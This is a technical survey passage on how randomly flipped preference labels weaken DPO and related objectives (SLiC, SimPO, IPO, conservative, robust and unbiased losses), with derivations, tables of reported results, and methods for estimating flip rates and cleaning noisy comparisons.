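DPO has no separate reward model that a developer could inspect before using it. A flipped label acts directly on the language model, making the worse response more probable and the better one less probable. In most experiments, random flips at realistic rates remove part of DPO's benefit without making the model worse than it was before training. The amount removed varies widely between studies.

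### How the loss weights each comparison

With $m$ for a pair's margin, the DPO loss on the pair is $-\log\sigma(m)$, and its slope is $-\sigma(-m)$. Rafailov and colleagues give the gradient of the whole loss as

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sigma(-m)\,\big(\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big)\Big]$$

Training moves the parameters against the gradient, which raises the probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one. The factor $\sigma(-m)$ weights the pair. It is close to 0 when the model's ranking of the two responses strongly agrees with the label, and close to 1 when it strongly disagrees. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version of the method without this weight could cause the model to degenerate.

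The same weight gives flipped pairs more influence as the model improves. Suppose the model gives the better response a margin of 3 on every pair. A correctly labeled pair has a weight of 0.05. A flipped pair swaps the responses, so its margin is −3 and its weight is 0.95. The table shows the weights at several margins, and the total influence of each group when 10% of the labels are flipped.

| Margin of the better response | Weight of a correct pair | Weight of a flipped pair | Pull of the correct 90% | Pull of the flipped 10% |
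|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.73 | 0.24 | 0.07 |
| 2.2 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.04 | 0.10 |

With 10% of pairs flipped and a margin of 3, the flipped pairs push the margin down more than twice as hard as the correct pairs push it up, so it shrinks. For a margin $m$ and a fraction $\varepsilon$ of flipped pairs, the two balance when $(1-\varepsilon)\,\sigma(-m) = \varepsilon\,\sigma(m)$, which gives $m = \log\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}$, or 2.2 with 10% flips, 1.4 with 20% and 0.8 with 30%. A reward model's margin shrinks in the same way, but in DPO the margin also measures how far the language model has moved from the reference model. Flips therefore leave the model closer to its starting point, as a larger $\beta$ would, though it still moves in the right direction.

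A large weight does not prove that a label is wrong, because a pair with a low margin may be a hard example with a correct label (Cho, Kim and Kim, 2026, *Learning Where It Matters*).

### When the model memorizes flipped pairs

This balance forms only if all pairs share one margin. In a real dataset the prompts differ, and a model with billions of parameters can fit each pair separately. The margin on a flipped pair, computed from its flipped label, can then rise from −3 to above zero while the margins on the correct pairs stay high. The loss $-\log\sigma(m)$ keeps falling as $m$ grows, so training keeps pushing the margin up. The model comes to prefer the worse response to that prompt, and the harm elsewhere depends on how far the change spreads to similar prompts.

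The training loss can reveal this kind of memorization. If 10% of the labels are flipped at random and a model can't tell which ones, its average loss can't fall below 0.33. With 1% flipped, the limit is 0.06. In *The Paradox of Preference*, Devanathan, Nathan and Kumar (2024) trained the 7-billion-parameter model Zephyr on 5,240 comparisons from users of a public chatbot site. The loss fell from 0.28 a quarter of the way through training to 0.03 at the end. Labels from the public almost certainly contain more than 1% errors, so the model must have memorized many of them.

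The model takes time to memorize flipped labels. When training begins, it is identical to the reference model, so every margin is zero and every pair has a weight of 0.5. Each flipped pair then roughly cancels one correct pair, which multiplies the speed of learning by about $1-2\varepsilon$ and has little other effect. The flipped pairs gain influence later in training, as wrong answers do in instruction tuning.

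Results in *ROPO* (2024) fit this account. GPT-4 compared summaries by a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters against reference summaries from the TL;DR dataset. Without added flips, the model's win rate rose from 49.0% after one epoch of DPO to 53.6% after two. With 20% of the labels flipped, it fell from 42.4% after one epoch to 39.2% after three.

### Adding errors to labels known to be correct

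Most experiments add flips to datasets that already contain an unknown number of errors. *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (Gao, Alon and Metzler, 2024) avoided this by using reward model scores to define the correct labels. Gao and colleagues trained a reward model with 11 billion parameters on TL;DR and another on the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF. A T5 model with 770 million parameters generated eight responses to each prompt, and they randomly grouped these responses into four pairs.

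They then introduced errors into 5% to 50% of the labels in three ways. The first flipped every label with the same probability. The second made errors more likely on close pairs, as in Im and Li's model of an uncertain rater. The third added random noise to each response's score before comparing the two, to imitate an imprecise reward model.

The reward model compared the T5 model's responses from before and after DPO. When fewer than 30% of the labels were wrong, another 10 percentage points of errors lowered the post-DPO responses' win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. The win rate was still above 50% with 45% errors and fell below 50% only when the labels were completely random.

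The 30-point drop emphasized in the abstract occurs only when labels are almost random. Rater agreement suggests error rates of 16% to 25% for common datasets, which lie on the flatter part of the curve. The curve's shape matches the growth in the amount of data needed to detect the true preference, which is about 6 times the amount needed with clean labels at 30% flips and 100 times at 45%.

At the same error rate, the three kinds of error did about equal harm, which is a little surprising because errors on close pairs should matter less. One possible reason is that many pairs were close. The paper's settings imply that a rater who followed the standard Bradley-Terry model would have mislabeled about 21% of the TL;DR pairs and 29% of the dialogue pairs.

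Stronger regularization did not help. Raising $\beta$ left the harm from errors about the same and sometimes lowered the win rate further. This makes sense because a larger $\beta$ restrains the model on correct and flipped pairs alike. More dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, made the results significantly worse.

Removing uncertain pairs worked better for two of the three kinds of error. When Gao and colleagues kept only pairs on which the reward model was at least 80% confident, the win rate rose for the two kinds that occur mainly in close pairs, even though this removed more than half the data. It did not rise for uniform flips, which are just as common among confident pairs. Developers can't copy this filter exactly, because the confidence scores came from the same reward model that defined the correct labels.

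### Adding flips to existing datasets

In a more recent experiment with lower flip rates, performance fell steadily as more labels were flipped. Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, trained a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters on 19,852 UltraFeedback comparisons for two epochs. A reward model then compared its responses with those of a model trained the same way without added flips. Averaged over three runs, the win rate was 45.9% with 10% of labels flipped, 41.7% with 20% and 34.5% with 30%. An equally good model would score 50%.

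Other papers report effects ranging from mild to severe. In *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024), DPO's win rate on one task fell only from 83.0% to 79.6% as the share of flipped labels rose from 10% to 30%. *CompassDPO* (2026) reports that DPO was highly sensitive to flips over the same range on a safety dataset.

Devanathan and colleagues concluded that the quality of preference data did not predict performance at all. They trained Zephyr on the 5,240 chatbot comparisons, once with the human labels and once with labels from GPT-4 Turbo, and flipped up to 75% of the labels. GPT-4 rated the resulting models from 1 to 10 on MT-Bench, where Zephyr had scored 6.75 before DPO. In the appendix, they repeated the test on about 61,000 UltraFeedback comparisons and on 100,000 from Stanford Human Preferences (SHP), which are based on votes on Reddit comments.

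| Training comparisons | No added flips | 5% flipped | 25% flipped | 50% flipped | 75% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, GPT-4 Turbo labels | 6.99 | 6.96 | 7.01 | 7.08 | 6.98 |
| Chatbot, human labels | 6.72 | 6.76 | 6.73 | 6.70 | 6.58 |
| UltraFeedback | 7.23 | 6.87 | 6.69 | 6.40 | 5.93 |
| SHP | 6.44 | 6.45 | 6.27 | 6.24 | 5.66 |

(For the two larger datasets, the paper gives the middle flip rate as 25% in one place and 20% in another.)

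The chatbot results do not show that DPO tolerates errors. Labels with 50% flips carry no information, and labels with 75% flips mostly favour the worse response, so a test sensitive to label quality should have shown a large drop. But even the unflipped human labels had not improved the model, so there was no gain for flips to remove. GPT-4 Turbo's labels seemed to help, but random labels helped at least as much.

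This also makes it hard to interpret the study's other main finding, that GPT-4 Turbo's labels produced a better model than human labels did. Three annotators who did not know which model was which also preferred the model trained on GPT-4 Turbo's labels, on 63 prompts to 46, with 51 ties. But if reversing the labels hardly changes the scores, the accuracy of the labels is unlikely to explain the difference.

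On the two larger datasets, flipping more labels lowered the scores, so the study's general conclusion does not hold for them. On UltraFeedback, flipping 5% of the labels removed about three-quarters of the gain from DPO. That figure is uncertain because training on different fractions of the unflipped data also changed the score by up to 0.2.

### Why the estimates differ

Part of the difference comes from the tests. Gao and colleagues used one reward model to define the correct labels and to judge the results, so their test covered almost everything the model could learn from the labels. MT-Bench covers eight subjects, including mathematics and coding, but the chatbot data had few examples for some of them. By the researchers' count, it had 1,336 examples on writing and 39 on science and technology.

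Training length also matters. With the same batch size, an epoch on UltraFeedback has nearly 12 times as many steps as one on the chatbot data, so training on flipped labels could change the model more. A model can also fit flipped labels without visible harm. Zephyr's loss on the chatbot data came close to zero, yet its answers to new questions hardly depended on which responses the labels favoured.

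When one response is clearly better in a consistent way, the model can learn the pattern despite many flipped labels, but each flip does more harm if the model memorizes it. For example, a flip between two nearly equal pieces of advice about stress does little harm, but a flip that favors advice to drink more alcohol teaches the model something harmful. This may be why DPO was so sensitive to flips on the safety dataset, where the worse response can be dangerous.

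Errors already in the data further complicate the comparison. *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (2024) notes that its data contain label noise even with no added flips. This existing noise leaves less benefit for the added flips to remove, but the added flips also push the data toward the steep part of Gao and colleagues' curve.

In the same study, DPO's accuracy on preference labels fell from 63.6% to 55.2% as the share of added label flips rose from zero to 40%. Errors in the test labels probably make the measured drop smaller than the real one, as they do for reward models.

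### A theory of when DPO tolerates flips

Im and Li prove that, under certain conditions, preference training can tolerate flip rates close to 50%. In their simplified setting, each response is a single token, and there are two kinds of prompt, each with a different correct token. The model represents each prompt as a vector of fixed length, and the vectors for each kind cluster around their own direction. A parameter $\gamma$ measures how tight the clusters are. The theorem applies to short training, in which the loss stays within a constant factor of its initial value.

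If the two clusters are tight and far enough apart, then below a threshold flip rate the model ranks almost all new comparisons correctly, and the bound on its error does not grow with the flip rate. The gap between the threshold and 50% is proportional to $\frac{2+\gamma}{\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{\log N}{N}}$, where $N$ is the number of comparisons, so four times as much data roughly halves the gap. When the clusters are loose, the number of comparisons needed grows at least as fast as $1/\big(\gamma^2(1-2\varepsilon)^2\big)$, ignoring logarithmic factors. At a flip rate of 50%, the expected error is 50%.

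Nearly the same guarantee holds when an uncertain rater causes the errors, once the uncertainty is converted into an equivalent flip rate. This result agrees with Gao and colleagues' finding that the kind of error made little difference, but it does not extend to flips that depend on features such as response length, which can teach the model a wrong rule.

Im and Li first tested the theory with artificial vectors and a linear model, and the results matched its predictions. They then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on statements that express or reject a particular trait, with flip rates from zero to 50%. One trait was a willingness to make acausal trades, deals between agents that cannot communicate. For this trait, the model represented the two kinds of statement very differently, and its accuracy declined little until the flip rate was fairly high. For a desire to remove safety precautions, the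 representations were closer together and accuracy declined sooner.

Robustness also depends on the model's own representations. An instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B separated the statements most clearly and was the most robust, while a 3-billion-parameter Llama separated them least and was the least robust. A developer could therefore measure the separation before training to estimate how much a dataset's errors are likely to matter.

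These tests are much easier than ordinary preference training because each response is one token and a single rule determines the right answer for each trait. Preferences between long responses depend on many features. Im and Li measured how often the model ranked two options correctly, not the quality of the text it wrote. The limit on training length also excludes most of the memorization that makes flipped pairs harmful in longer runs.

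### SLiC and SimPO

Sequence likelihood calibration (SLiC) can use the same margin as DPO with the loss $\max(0, 1-m)$. A pair has a weight of 1 while its margin is below 1 and a weight of 0 after that. If all pairs share a margin, that margin settles at 1 for any flip rate below 50%, whereas the DPO margin shrinks as the flip rate rises. A flipped pair that the model has memorized also stops contributing to the gradient once its margin reaches 1.

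In principle, then, SLiC should withstand flipped labels better than DPO. But in Im and Li's experiments, accuracy followed similar trends with DPO, SLiC and a third loss, IPO. Short training may explain this, because all three losses have a nearly constant slope while the margins are close to zero.

SimPO changes the margin itself. It scores a response by its average log-probability per token, without a reference model, and subtracts a target margin $m_0$ from the difference between the two scores:

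$$-\log\sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) - m_0\right)$$

Here $|y|$ is the number of tokens in the response. A pair's weight is $\sigma(m_0-m)$, where $m$ is now the difference between the SimPO scores, so both correct and flipped pairs keep a large weight for longer than in DPO. SimPO also has no reference model to limit how far a flipped pair can move the language model.

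Sun, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model using SimPO. Its average over three win rates, two from AlpacaEval 2 and one from Arena-Hard, a similar test, rose from 16.8% before training to 26.9% after training without added flips. The average reached 24.9% with 10% flips and 23.1% with 20%. The model therefore kept 80% and 62% of the gain, close to the factor of $1-2\varepsilon$ by which flips slow early learning. Two flip rates are too few to show that this match is more than a coincidence.

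In a similar experiment, Cho and colleagues found that flipping 20% of the labels lowered the length-controlled win rate of a Mistral model trained with SimPO from 32.1% to 25.1%, which removed almost half of its gain. DPO scored higher than that in their tests, reaching 26.8% without added flips. In Sun and colleagues' tests, SimPO with 20% flips scored 24.5%, higher than the 22.5% for DPO without added flips. Sun and colleagues did not train DPO on the flipped labels, so their results can't show which method flipped labels harm more.

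## Training objectives that soften or correct the labels

Plain DPO treats every label as certain, which is why flipped pairs gain influence as training goes on. Several newer objectives change the loss to allow for labels that may be wrong. Most of them also work for reward models, which use the same function of the margin. The plain loss on a pair with margin $m$ is $\ell(m) = -\log\sigma(m)$, and the loss with the label reversed is $\ell(-m)$. The two losses differ by the margin, $\ell(-m) = \ell(m) + m$, which makes the objectives easier to compare.

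### Conservative DPO

Conservative DPO, a form of label smoothing, mixes the losses for both orders, using the developer's estimate of the flip rate $\varepsilon$:

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(m) + \varepsilon\,\ell(-m) \;=\; \ell(m) + \varepsilon m$$

The extra term penalizes large margins. For a single pair, the loss is lowest at $m = \log\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}$, which is 1.39 for $\varepsilon = 0.2$. Above that value, training pushes the margin back down, so fitting a memorized label more strongly no longer lowers the loss.

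Smoothing with $\varepsilon = 0.2$ limits the harm from a flipped pair but doesn't reverse it, because the pair still has a target margin of 1.39 in the wrong direction. When similar pairs share a margin, smoothing also shrinks it more than the flipped labels already do. With 20% of labels flipped, the margin on a unanimous preference falls from 1.39 under plain DPO to 0.75, the same as if 32% of the labels were flipped without smoothing.

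In *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels*, conservative DPO predicted a judge's preferences better on average than plain DPO, but wrote worse plans for everyday tasks. The paper's explanation is that a model can match the preference probabilities and still have its most probable response in a low-quality region, if the training data has a peak there. A simpler explanation for part of the result may be that both methods used $\beta = 0.1$. Conservative DPO's smaller target margins keep it closer to the reference model, so a lower $\beta$ might have narrowed the gap.

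### Robust DPO

Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, subtract the reversed loss instead of adding it:

$$\hat\ell(m) = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(m) - \varepsilon\,\ell(-m)}{1-2\varepsilon} \;=\; \ell(m) - \frac{\varepsilon}{1-2\varepsilon}\,m$$

If labels flip at random with probability $\varepsilon$, the average of this loss equals the plain loss on the correct label. To prove it, let $m$ be the margin of the truly better response. The label is correct with probability $1-\varepsilon$, giving a loss of $\hat\ell(m)$, and flipped with probability $\varepsilon$, giving $\hat\ell(-m)$. The average is

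$$\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\big[(1-\varepsilon)\ell(m) - \varepsilon\ell(-m)\big] + \varepsilon\big[(1-\varepsilon)\ell(-m) - \varepsilon\ell(m)\big]}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

The two $\ell(-m)$ terms cancel. The coefficient of $\ell(m)$ is $\frac{(1-\varepsilon)^2-\varepsilon^2}{1-2\varepsilon}$, which is 1 because $(1-\varepsilon)^2-\varepsilon^2 = 1-2\varepsilon$.

The correction works only on average. It pushes the model harder than plain DPO toward every recorded label, including flipped ones, and relies on the more numerous correct labels to outweigh the flipped ones. The loss on a single pair also has no lower bound. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, it is −0.95 at a margin of 3 and −10 at a margin of 30. A model that can fit each pair separately can therefore keep lowering its loss by memorizing flipped labels.

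The loss also becomes very noisy as $\varepsilon$ approaches one half. Its standard deviation over random flips is $|m|\sqrt{\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)}/(1-2\varepsilon)$. For a margin of $m = 3$, this is 2.0 at a 20% flip rate, 7.3 at 40% and 14.9 at 45%. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues note that dropping the divisor keeps the variance bounded without changing the best solution. But this shrinks the signal and the noise by the same factor, so the developer still needs more data. For a simplified model with a fixed representation of the text, they prove that robust DPO needs about $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ times as many comparisons as DPO on clean labels, the same factor as for an ordinary reward model.

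In their main experiment, GPT-2 Large learned to write positive film reviews from 10,000 comparisons, 40% of them flipped. A sentiment classifier supplied the true scores. After 1,000 steps, robust DPO averaged 0.99, which matched plain DPO trained on unflipped labels. On the flipped labels, plain DPO averaged 0.88 and conservative DPO 0.83. When the researchers instead trained a reward model on the flipped labels and then used reinforcement learning, smoothing did help, raising the score from 0.78 with the plain loss to 0.87. The robust loss raised it to 0.94.

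This test favours robust DPO, because the researchers chose the flip rate and the preference depends on a single, easily learned feature. The three DPO methods ranked in the same order on HH-RLHF, where the researchers set $\varepsilon$ to 0.1. Robust DPO improved a Llama 2 7B model's win rate by 51%, plain DPO by 46% and conservative DPO by 39%.

### IPO

Identity preference optimization (IPO) replaces the logarithmic loss with a squared one. In terms of the DPO margin, and up to a constant factor, it is

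$$\big(m - \tfrac{1}{2}\big)^2$$

In plain DPO, the margin can grow without limit even when the labels are correct, which weakens the penalty for drifting from the reference model. IPO prevents this by setting a target margin of one half for every pair.

IPO's finite target doesn't distinguish wrong labels from correct ones. IPO still trains a flipped pair toward a target of $\frac{1}{2}$ in the wrong direction. When similar pairs share a margin, flips at rate $\varepsilon$ reduce that margin to $(1-2\varepsilon)/2$, or 0.3 at a 20% flip rate. Applying the robust correction to IPO only raises the target from $\frac{1}{2}$ to $\frac{1}{2(1-2\varepsilon)}$. Lowering $\beta$ has the same effect, so tuning $\beta$ already corrects for the average effect of uniform flips.

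Results for IPO vary widely. In the film-review experiment it scored 0.82, below plain DPO. In *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels*, with no added label flips, it beat responses from a larger model on 91% of helpfulness prompts, compared with 86% for DPO. On planning tasks it did so only 56% of the time, compared with 83% for DPO.

IPO also offers little protection against systematic errors. *Robust Preference Optimization* (2024) instead tested training the language model to match the scores of a separate reward model. This approach did about as well as the direct methods on unbiased preference data and significantly better than DPO and IPO on biased data.

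### Geometric averaging

Conservative and robust DPO usually apply one flip rate to the whole dataset. Geometric-averaged DPO instead uses a soft label $\hat p$ for each pair, the estimated probability that the chosen response is better. It might be the share of raters who chose that response, or a model judge's confidence. The method replaces each response's probability with a weighted geometric average of both responses' probabilities, which simplifies to

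$$-\log\sigma\big((2\hat p - 1)\,m\big)$$

The loss multiplies the margin by 0.9 for a pair with $\hat p = 0.95$ and by 0.1 for a pair with $\hat p = 0.55$. A pair with $\hat p = 0.5$ has no effect. Conservative DPO with the same soft label would push that pair's margin toward zero, which changes the model even though neither response is better.

The method needs information about individual pairs, because it is equivalent to plain DPO with a smaller $\beta$ if every pair has the same $\hat p$. It also can't correct a wrong label assigned with high confidence, since a label with $\hat p = 0.95$ has nearly full influence.

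The researchers tested this with a small PaLM 2 model that wrote plans for tasks such as seeing a film. A larger PaLM 2 model supplied the soft labels, some of which the researchers flipped. The table shows how often the larger model, acting as judge, preferred the trained model's plan to one it had written itself. Before preference training, the figure was 47.7%.

| Method | No added flips | 10% flipped | 20% flipped | 30% flipped |
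|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 83.2 | 83.0 | 81.5 | 79.6 |
| Conservative DPO | 76.0 | 73.4 | 71.7 | 70.6 |
| Geometric-averaged DPO | 85.5 | 84.3 | 82.8 | 81.1 |

Geometric averaging gave the best result at every flip rate, but it isn't clearly more robust to flipped labels. Its win rate fell by 4.4 points as the flip rate rose from zero to 30%, compared with 3.6 for plain DPO. Most of its lead was already there without added flips. Each figure comes from one training run and 861 test prompts, so differences of 1 or 2 points are uncertain.

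Plain DPO may have lost so little because the better plans were generally more detailed, a pattern that would be easy to learn even with many flipped labels. Each training pair had one plan written by a person and one by the larger model, and the judge's instructions favoured complete, informative plans.

### The unbiased loss

Wang and colleagues, in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*, have the model predict the recorded label, flips included. If the margin is $m$ and labels flip with probability $\varepsilon$, the recorded label has probability $(1-\varepsilon)\sigma(m) + \varepsilon\sigma(-m)$. Taking the negative logarithm and dropping a constant gives their loss:

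$$-\log\frac{e^m + a}{e^m + 1}, \qquad a = \frac{\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon}$$

Ray Chowdhury and colleagues had described an equivalent loss in 2024 and called it biased, because its average under label flips does not equal the DPO loss on clean labels. Wang and colleagues call it unbiased because it is minimized by the same margin that clean labels would give. Both descriptions are correct. Robust DPO has the same best margin when similar pairs share a margin, but the two losses weight individual pairs very differently. The table gives the weight with which each loss pushes a pair toward its recorded label, for $\varepsilon = 0.2$.

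| Margin according to the label | Plain DPO | Conservative DPO | Robust DPO | Unbiased loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.95 | 0.75 | 1.29 | 0.12 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.83 | 0.30 |
| 1.39 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.53 | 0.14 |
| 3 | 0.05 | −0.15 | 0.38 | 0.04 |

The unbiased loss gives a label little weight when the model assigns it a very low probability, so a flipped pair loses influence as the model improves. The loss on a single pair also stays between 0 and $-\log a$, which is 1.39 here. However, a correct label also gets little weight if the model assigns it a very low probability. If a model has learned a misconception, the few labels that contradict it hardly affect training.

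### A comparison at three flip rates

Wang and colleagues compared these losses on the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF, on TL;DR and on UltraFeedback. They trained for three epochs and tuned each method's settings. GPT-5 again compared the resulting responses with the model's responses from before preference training, on 1,000 prompts per dataset. The reward models were tested with best-of-20 selection. The table shows the results for Llama models with 3 billion parameters (8 billion for UltraFeedback, which had no added flips). Dr. DPO, from *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models*, reduces the influence of pairs with a high loss.

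| Training loss | HH, 0% | HH, 20% | HH, 40% | TL;DR, 0% | TL;DR, 20% | TL;DR, 40% | UltraFeedback, 0% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model, plain | 80.0 | 78.3 | 69.7 | 79.4 | 76.4 | 69.1 | 68.9 |
| Reward model, smoothed | 80.7 | 76.1 | 70.1 | 80.8 | 76.5 | 69.9 | 66.5 |
| Reward model, robust | 79.9 | 78.3 | 72.4 | 77.3 | 77.7 | 68.6 | 63.6 |
| Reward model, unbiased | 81.4 | 78.9 | 72.6 | 82.8 | 83.2 | 77.5 | 72.5 |
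| DPO, plain | 85.4 | 80.4 | 69.8 | 72.2 | 64.6 | 56.1 | 65.4 |
| DPO, conservative | 85.3 | 80.2 | 70.9 | 69.6 | 61.0 | 57.0 | 63.1 |
| IPO | 85.6 | 89.3 | 80.0 | 86.5 | 80.3 | 69.3 | 72.7 |
| DPO, robust | 88.0 | 89.3 | 84.4 | 85.9 | 83.5 | 77.3 | 72.1 |
| Dr. DPO | 88.2 | 88.2 | 81.6 | 86.8 | 84.3 | 82.9 | 65.8 |
| DPO, unbiased | 90.8 | 90.4 | 85.6 | 86.3 | 85.3 | 77.2 | 74.3 |

With 40% of the labels flipped, robust DPO and the unbiased loss beat plain DPO by 15 to 21 points. Smoothing made little difference to either DPO or reward-model training. For reward models, the robust loss did no better on average than the plain one. The DPO variants gave similar results on a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, averaging 65.9% for plain DPO, 74.5% for robust DPO and 79.4% for the unbiased loss across the six HH and TL;DR settings.

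Much of the unbiased loss's advantage probably doesn't come from correcting flipped labels. On TL;DR with no added flips, it beat plain DPO by 14 points, but so did IPO, which has no correction for wrong labels. All the methods used the same $\beta$ on each dataset, even though they move the model different distances from the reference model at a given $\beta$. Plain DPO might have come much closer with its own best $\beta$ and a shorter training run.

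Other tests in the paper also support the unbiased loss, though with smaller gains. Three people judged responses to 100 prompts from the Qwen3 model trained on HH-RLHF with 40% flips. They gave the unbiased loss a win rate of 67.6% and plain DPO 62.6%, a gap of 5 points, compared with 9 points when GPT-5 was the judge. In full reinforcement learning at the same flip rate, the unbiased reward model raised the win rate from 48.5% to 56.5%. The unbiased loss also did best when the researchers concentrated the flips on pairs with similar scores, reaching 68.0%, compared with 63.7% for robust DPO and 56.4% for DPO.

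### Estimating the flip rate

Conservative, robust and unbiased training all need a value for $\varepsilon$. If several people labeled the same pairs, a developer can start from the share $A$ of cases in which two raters agree. Under uniform flips,

$$\varepsilon = \frac{1-\sqrt{2A-1}}{2}$$

Like any measure of agreement, this counts differences in taste as flips and misses shared mistakes.

A developer can also have careful raters relabel a random sample. If 20% of 200 labels are wrong, the sampling error is about 5.5 percentage points either way, not counting the raters' own mistakes. Published figures give only a rough starting range. *ROPO* cites reports of 20% to 40% noise in preference data, but those include ambiguous pairs, and the 2026 audit of HH-RLHF suggests a lower rate of clear mistakes.

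Ray Chowdhury and colleagues assume in their theory that $\varepsilon$ is known. In practice, they recommend cross-validation, which means training with several values and keeping the one that does best on held-out data. Uniform flips in the held-out labels do not change which model is expected to score best. Comparing the robust loss across values of $\varepsilon$ would be misleading, because raising $\varepsilon$ alone lowers the loss of any model that mostly agrees with the labels.

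Preference data alone often doesn't show whether labels were flipped or people genuinely disagreed. If 74% of labels favour response A, perhaps 90% of people prefer A and 20% of the labels are flipped, or perhaps 74% prefer it and none are. Pairs with an obvious answer help, because any label for the worse response is a mistake. But raters probably make fewer mistakes on these pairs than on difficult ones, so the flip rate measured on them is probably too low for the rest of the data. *RE-PO* doesn't assume that all labels are equally reliable, so it doesn't use a single flip rate.

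### When the estimate is wrong

If 90% of people prefer A, clean labels would give a margin of 2.20. The table shows each loss's target margin when 20% of those labels are flipped and similar pairs share a single margin.

| Assumed flip rate | Conservative | Robust | Unbiased |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.05 | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| 10% | 0.81 | 1.39 | 1.39 |
| 20% | 0.59 | 2.20 | 2.20 |
| 30% | 0.39 | No limit | No limit |

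Underestimating the flip rate means the robust and unbiased losses only partly correct for flipped labels. Overestimating it makes them treat real differences of opinion as noise, and the margin that minimizes the loss becomes infinite. Overestimation is worse for robust DPO, which keeps pushing the margin up at full strength, while the unbiased loss pushes less and less as the margin grows.

Wang and colleagues prove that overestimating $\varepsilon$ is harmless for their loss, but they assume that every pair has one response that everyone would prefer if no one made errors. Their suggested default for a rescaled version of the loss is $a = 0.8$, which corresponds to a flip rate of 44%. With that setting, the loss treats any response favoured by more than 56% of labels as certainly better. That may be reasonable for factual questions, but on a matter of taste it would turn a 60–40 split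 into a near-certain preference.

Training with a correct overall flip rate can still make a systematic error worse. In the earlier example, raters chose agreement with the user over a correction in 60% of cases, which gave the correction a margin of −0.41. If the developer sets $\varepsilon$ to 0.2 for the whole dataset, the robust and unbiased losses treat some of the labels for the correction as accidental flips and lower its margin to −0.69. Smoothing raises the margin to −0.24, which still favors agreement.

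## Finding and correcting the wrong comparisons

The conservative, robust and unbiased losses usually apply one flip rate to a whole dataset, so they treat careful and careless labels alike. Other methods look for individual wrong comparisons, then remove, reverse or down-weight them. Most of these methods treat a label as probably flipped if a partly trained model's prediction strongly contradicts it.

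### What a contradiction can mean

Let $m$ be a pair's margin according to its recorded label. If labels flip at rate $\varepsilon$ and the model's probabilities are accurate, Bayes' rule gives the probability that the label is flipped:

$$\frac{\varepsilon\,\sigma(-m)}{(1-\varepsilon)\,\sigma(m)+\varepsilon\,\sigma(-m)}$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, the probability that a comparison is mislabelled is 1% for a margin of 3, 20% for a margin of 0 and 83% for a margin of −3.

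The model learned its preferences from the same labels it is used to check. If those labels trained it to agree with users' false statements, a method that relies on its preferences will discard or reverse the labels that could have fixed this bias. The model may also contradict a correct label because the pair is hard to judge.

Luo and colleagues' method, reliability-weighted DPO, flags pairs whose labels clearly contradict the model's own ranking. They tested it on UltraFeedback after flipping some of the labels themselves, so they could check which flagged pairs had been flipped. With 20% of the labels flipped, the method flagged 31% of the flipped pairs, but only 40% of all the pairs it flagged had been flipped. That share was 24% at a 10% flip rate and 50% at a 30% flip rate. Some of the other flagged pairs may have been mislabeled in UltraFeedback already.

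### Cleaning the data before training

PerpCorrect, from *Perplexity-Aware Correction for Robust Alignment with Noisy Preferences* (2024), starts with a small set of comparisons known to be correct. It trains a separate model on them, then uses that model to score every other pair by subtracting the log-perplexity of the rejected response from that of the chosen one. If the chosen response has a perplexity of 12 and the rejected one has 4, the difference is $\log 12 - \log 4 = 1.1$. A large positive difference suggests a flipped label, because the chosen response is much less likely under the model than the rejected one.

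PerpCorrect then adds the pairs with the most extreme differences to the separate model's training data, after reversing the labels that appear flipped, and uses the retrained model to correct the whole dataset. The clean set makes the reasoning less circular by providing evidence from outside the noisy data. But the method can't correct a bias that none of the clean examples reveal, and a rare name can give a good response a high perplexity.

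*Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model* (Lin, Lu and colleagues, 2025) proposes training a first reward model and discarding the pairs whose two responses it scores similarly. The filter uses the absolute gap between the scores, which does not depend on which response the label favours. A pair whose preferred response scores 6 points below the rejected one therefore stays in the data, although its label is much more suspect than that of a pair whose preferred response scores 0.1 points higher.

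The theoretical argument for the filter has a weakness. If people prefer the chosen response with probability $p$, training on a single label treats that preference as certain. The squared difference between the resulting loss and the correct one is $(1-p)^2m^2$, where $m$ is the margin. Lin and colleagues split the average of this expression into one factor for $p$ and one for $m$, and conclude that pairs with a high $p$ are best. But they also define $p$ as $\sigma(m)$, so the factors cannot vary separately. The squared difference is 0.077 when $p = 0.8$ and 0.002 when $p = 0.99$, but it is zero for an exact tie ($p = 0.5$), which the filter would remove first.

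A better reason to remove close calls is that their labels are often arbitrary. The researchers had GPT-4 judge 512 HH-RLHF pairs 12 times each. GPT-4 gave the same answer all 12 times for less than 40% of pairs in the fifth with the smallest gaps, compared with more than half in the fifth with the largest gaps. In that top fifth, its accuracy against the original labels was 83%. Lin and colleagues report that filtering improved models trained by reinforcement learning and by DPO. They also report higher "calibrated accuracy", but this is calculated from the reward model's own confidence, so a more confident model scores higher even if its rankings are no better.

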